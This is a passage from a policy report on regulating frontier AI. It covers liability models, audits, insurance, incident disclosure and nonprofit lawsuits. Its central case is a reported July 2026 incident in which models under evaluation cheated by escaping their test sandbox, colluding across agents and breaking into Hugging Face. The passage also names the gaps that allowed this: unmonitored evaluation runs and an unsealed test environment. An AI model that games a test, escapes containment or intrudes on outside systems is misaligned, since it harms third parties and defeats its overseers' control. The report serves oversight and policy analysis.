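With a standard of 0.38, safety falls by about a quarter, and the developer does slightly better than without any rule. A standard at or above the original level of 0.50 cannot backfire. Suitable standards for both companies make the product safer and both companies richer, because neither has to worry that the other will do less than its share.

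The backfiring result assumes that costs rise with the square of the improvement, though Laufer and colleagues expect it to hold for similar cost curves. It also assumes penalties so severe that nobody risks them. Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of competition between specialists. Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies. But both give reasons not to regulate only the businesses that use AI, and the frontier AI laws in Europe, California, New York and Illinois rightly put duties on the developer.

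### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Some models tried to cheat by escaping from the test environment, reaching the internet and breaking into Hugging Face to find information that would improve their scores. METR found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted five days later that its models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth points out that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

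An auditor with access to OpenAI's test systems could have noticed two weaknesses beforehand. The employee who spoke to Booth said that OpenAI carefully monitored agents on its coding platform but did not by default monitor models under evaluation. The test environment was also not truly sealed, because it was connected to a service for downloading software. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems like those in nuclear plants, told Booth that nuclear plants often cut such systems off from the internet entirely. An auditor could have found both weaknesses without any advance in the science of AI testing, but no law required an audit.

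A regulator could have ordered OpenAI to seal and monitor its tests, but according to Booth, no law covered the security of models that a company uses internally. OpenAI didn't even have to disclose the attack, because the California and New York laws require reports only of incidents that could be catastrophic. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have required disclosure. With a lower threshold, reports of earlier escapes might also have prompted someone to inspect the test systems before July.

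An insurer could have required tests to be sealed and monitored as a condition of cover, much as cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication. But an accident with limited damage costs an insurer little, so the expected savings on such claims would not have covered the cost of a thorough inspection. The larger danger was of losses far above OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover.

Courts could do very little before the attack, because Hugging Face had no reason to sue. The threat of a lawsuit was the main legal pressure on OpenAI. California had strengthened that threat in January with a law that prevents a company that develops or uses AI from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Six months later, the threat had not been enough to make OpenAI secure its tests.

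After the attack, OpenAI invited outside investigators. METR's team planned to spend two days at the company, and OpenAI invited it back twice to fill gaps the team had pointed out. But the agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. METR could therefore explain what the agents did, but it could not determine whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, which is what an enforcer most needs to know.

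METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents. It acknowledged that this concern affected some judgments about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not have to weigh that risk. According to The Decoder, METR has urged companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones.

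Public authorities moved more slowly. Stanciuc reports that the European Commission had still not opened a formal investigation by early December. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam had tried to add rules on containing models to the bill. Neither OpenAI nor its insurers seem to have announced any change to the company's insurance terms.

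In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised to improve its security and monitoring. These may be good plans, but no American regulator has to approve them or check that OpenAI carries them out.

### Lawsuits by nonprofits

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed the first lawsuit over the attack. The group accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and relies on the new ban on blaming autonomous AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

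The new law removes one defense but does not settle the case. The nonprofit accuses OpenAI of accessing Hugging Face's systems "knowingly and without permission", and OpenAI can argue that it did not know what its agents were doing. The complaint alleges that the company knew they were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could demand internal records that METR's agreed scope did not cover. That would be an advantage of courts over invited investigators, though getting the records might take years.

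A second lawsuit asks a court to act before a catastrophe. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

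The nonprofits are private enforcers with no bounty to collect, because California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop a practice but doesn't award them damages. They therefore have no reason to wait for a larger violation. Unlike most private monitors, they also don't depend on the developers for access or money. However, they have to show that the practice cost them money or property. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet this test by spending its resources to counter a practice that harms its mission, but that argument is harder to make about a disaster that hasn't happened.

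The executives' warnings are evidence that they take the danger seriously, but they don't establish which precautions would be adequate. A judge who wanted to permit some development would have to decide which models are too dangerous, with less technical help than the understaffed AI Office has. Executives could also learn to keep quiet about risks if their warnings were used as evidence. A court could write and supervise an order to seal test environments and monitor every model inside them much more easily than an order to halt frontier development.
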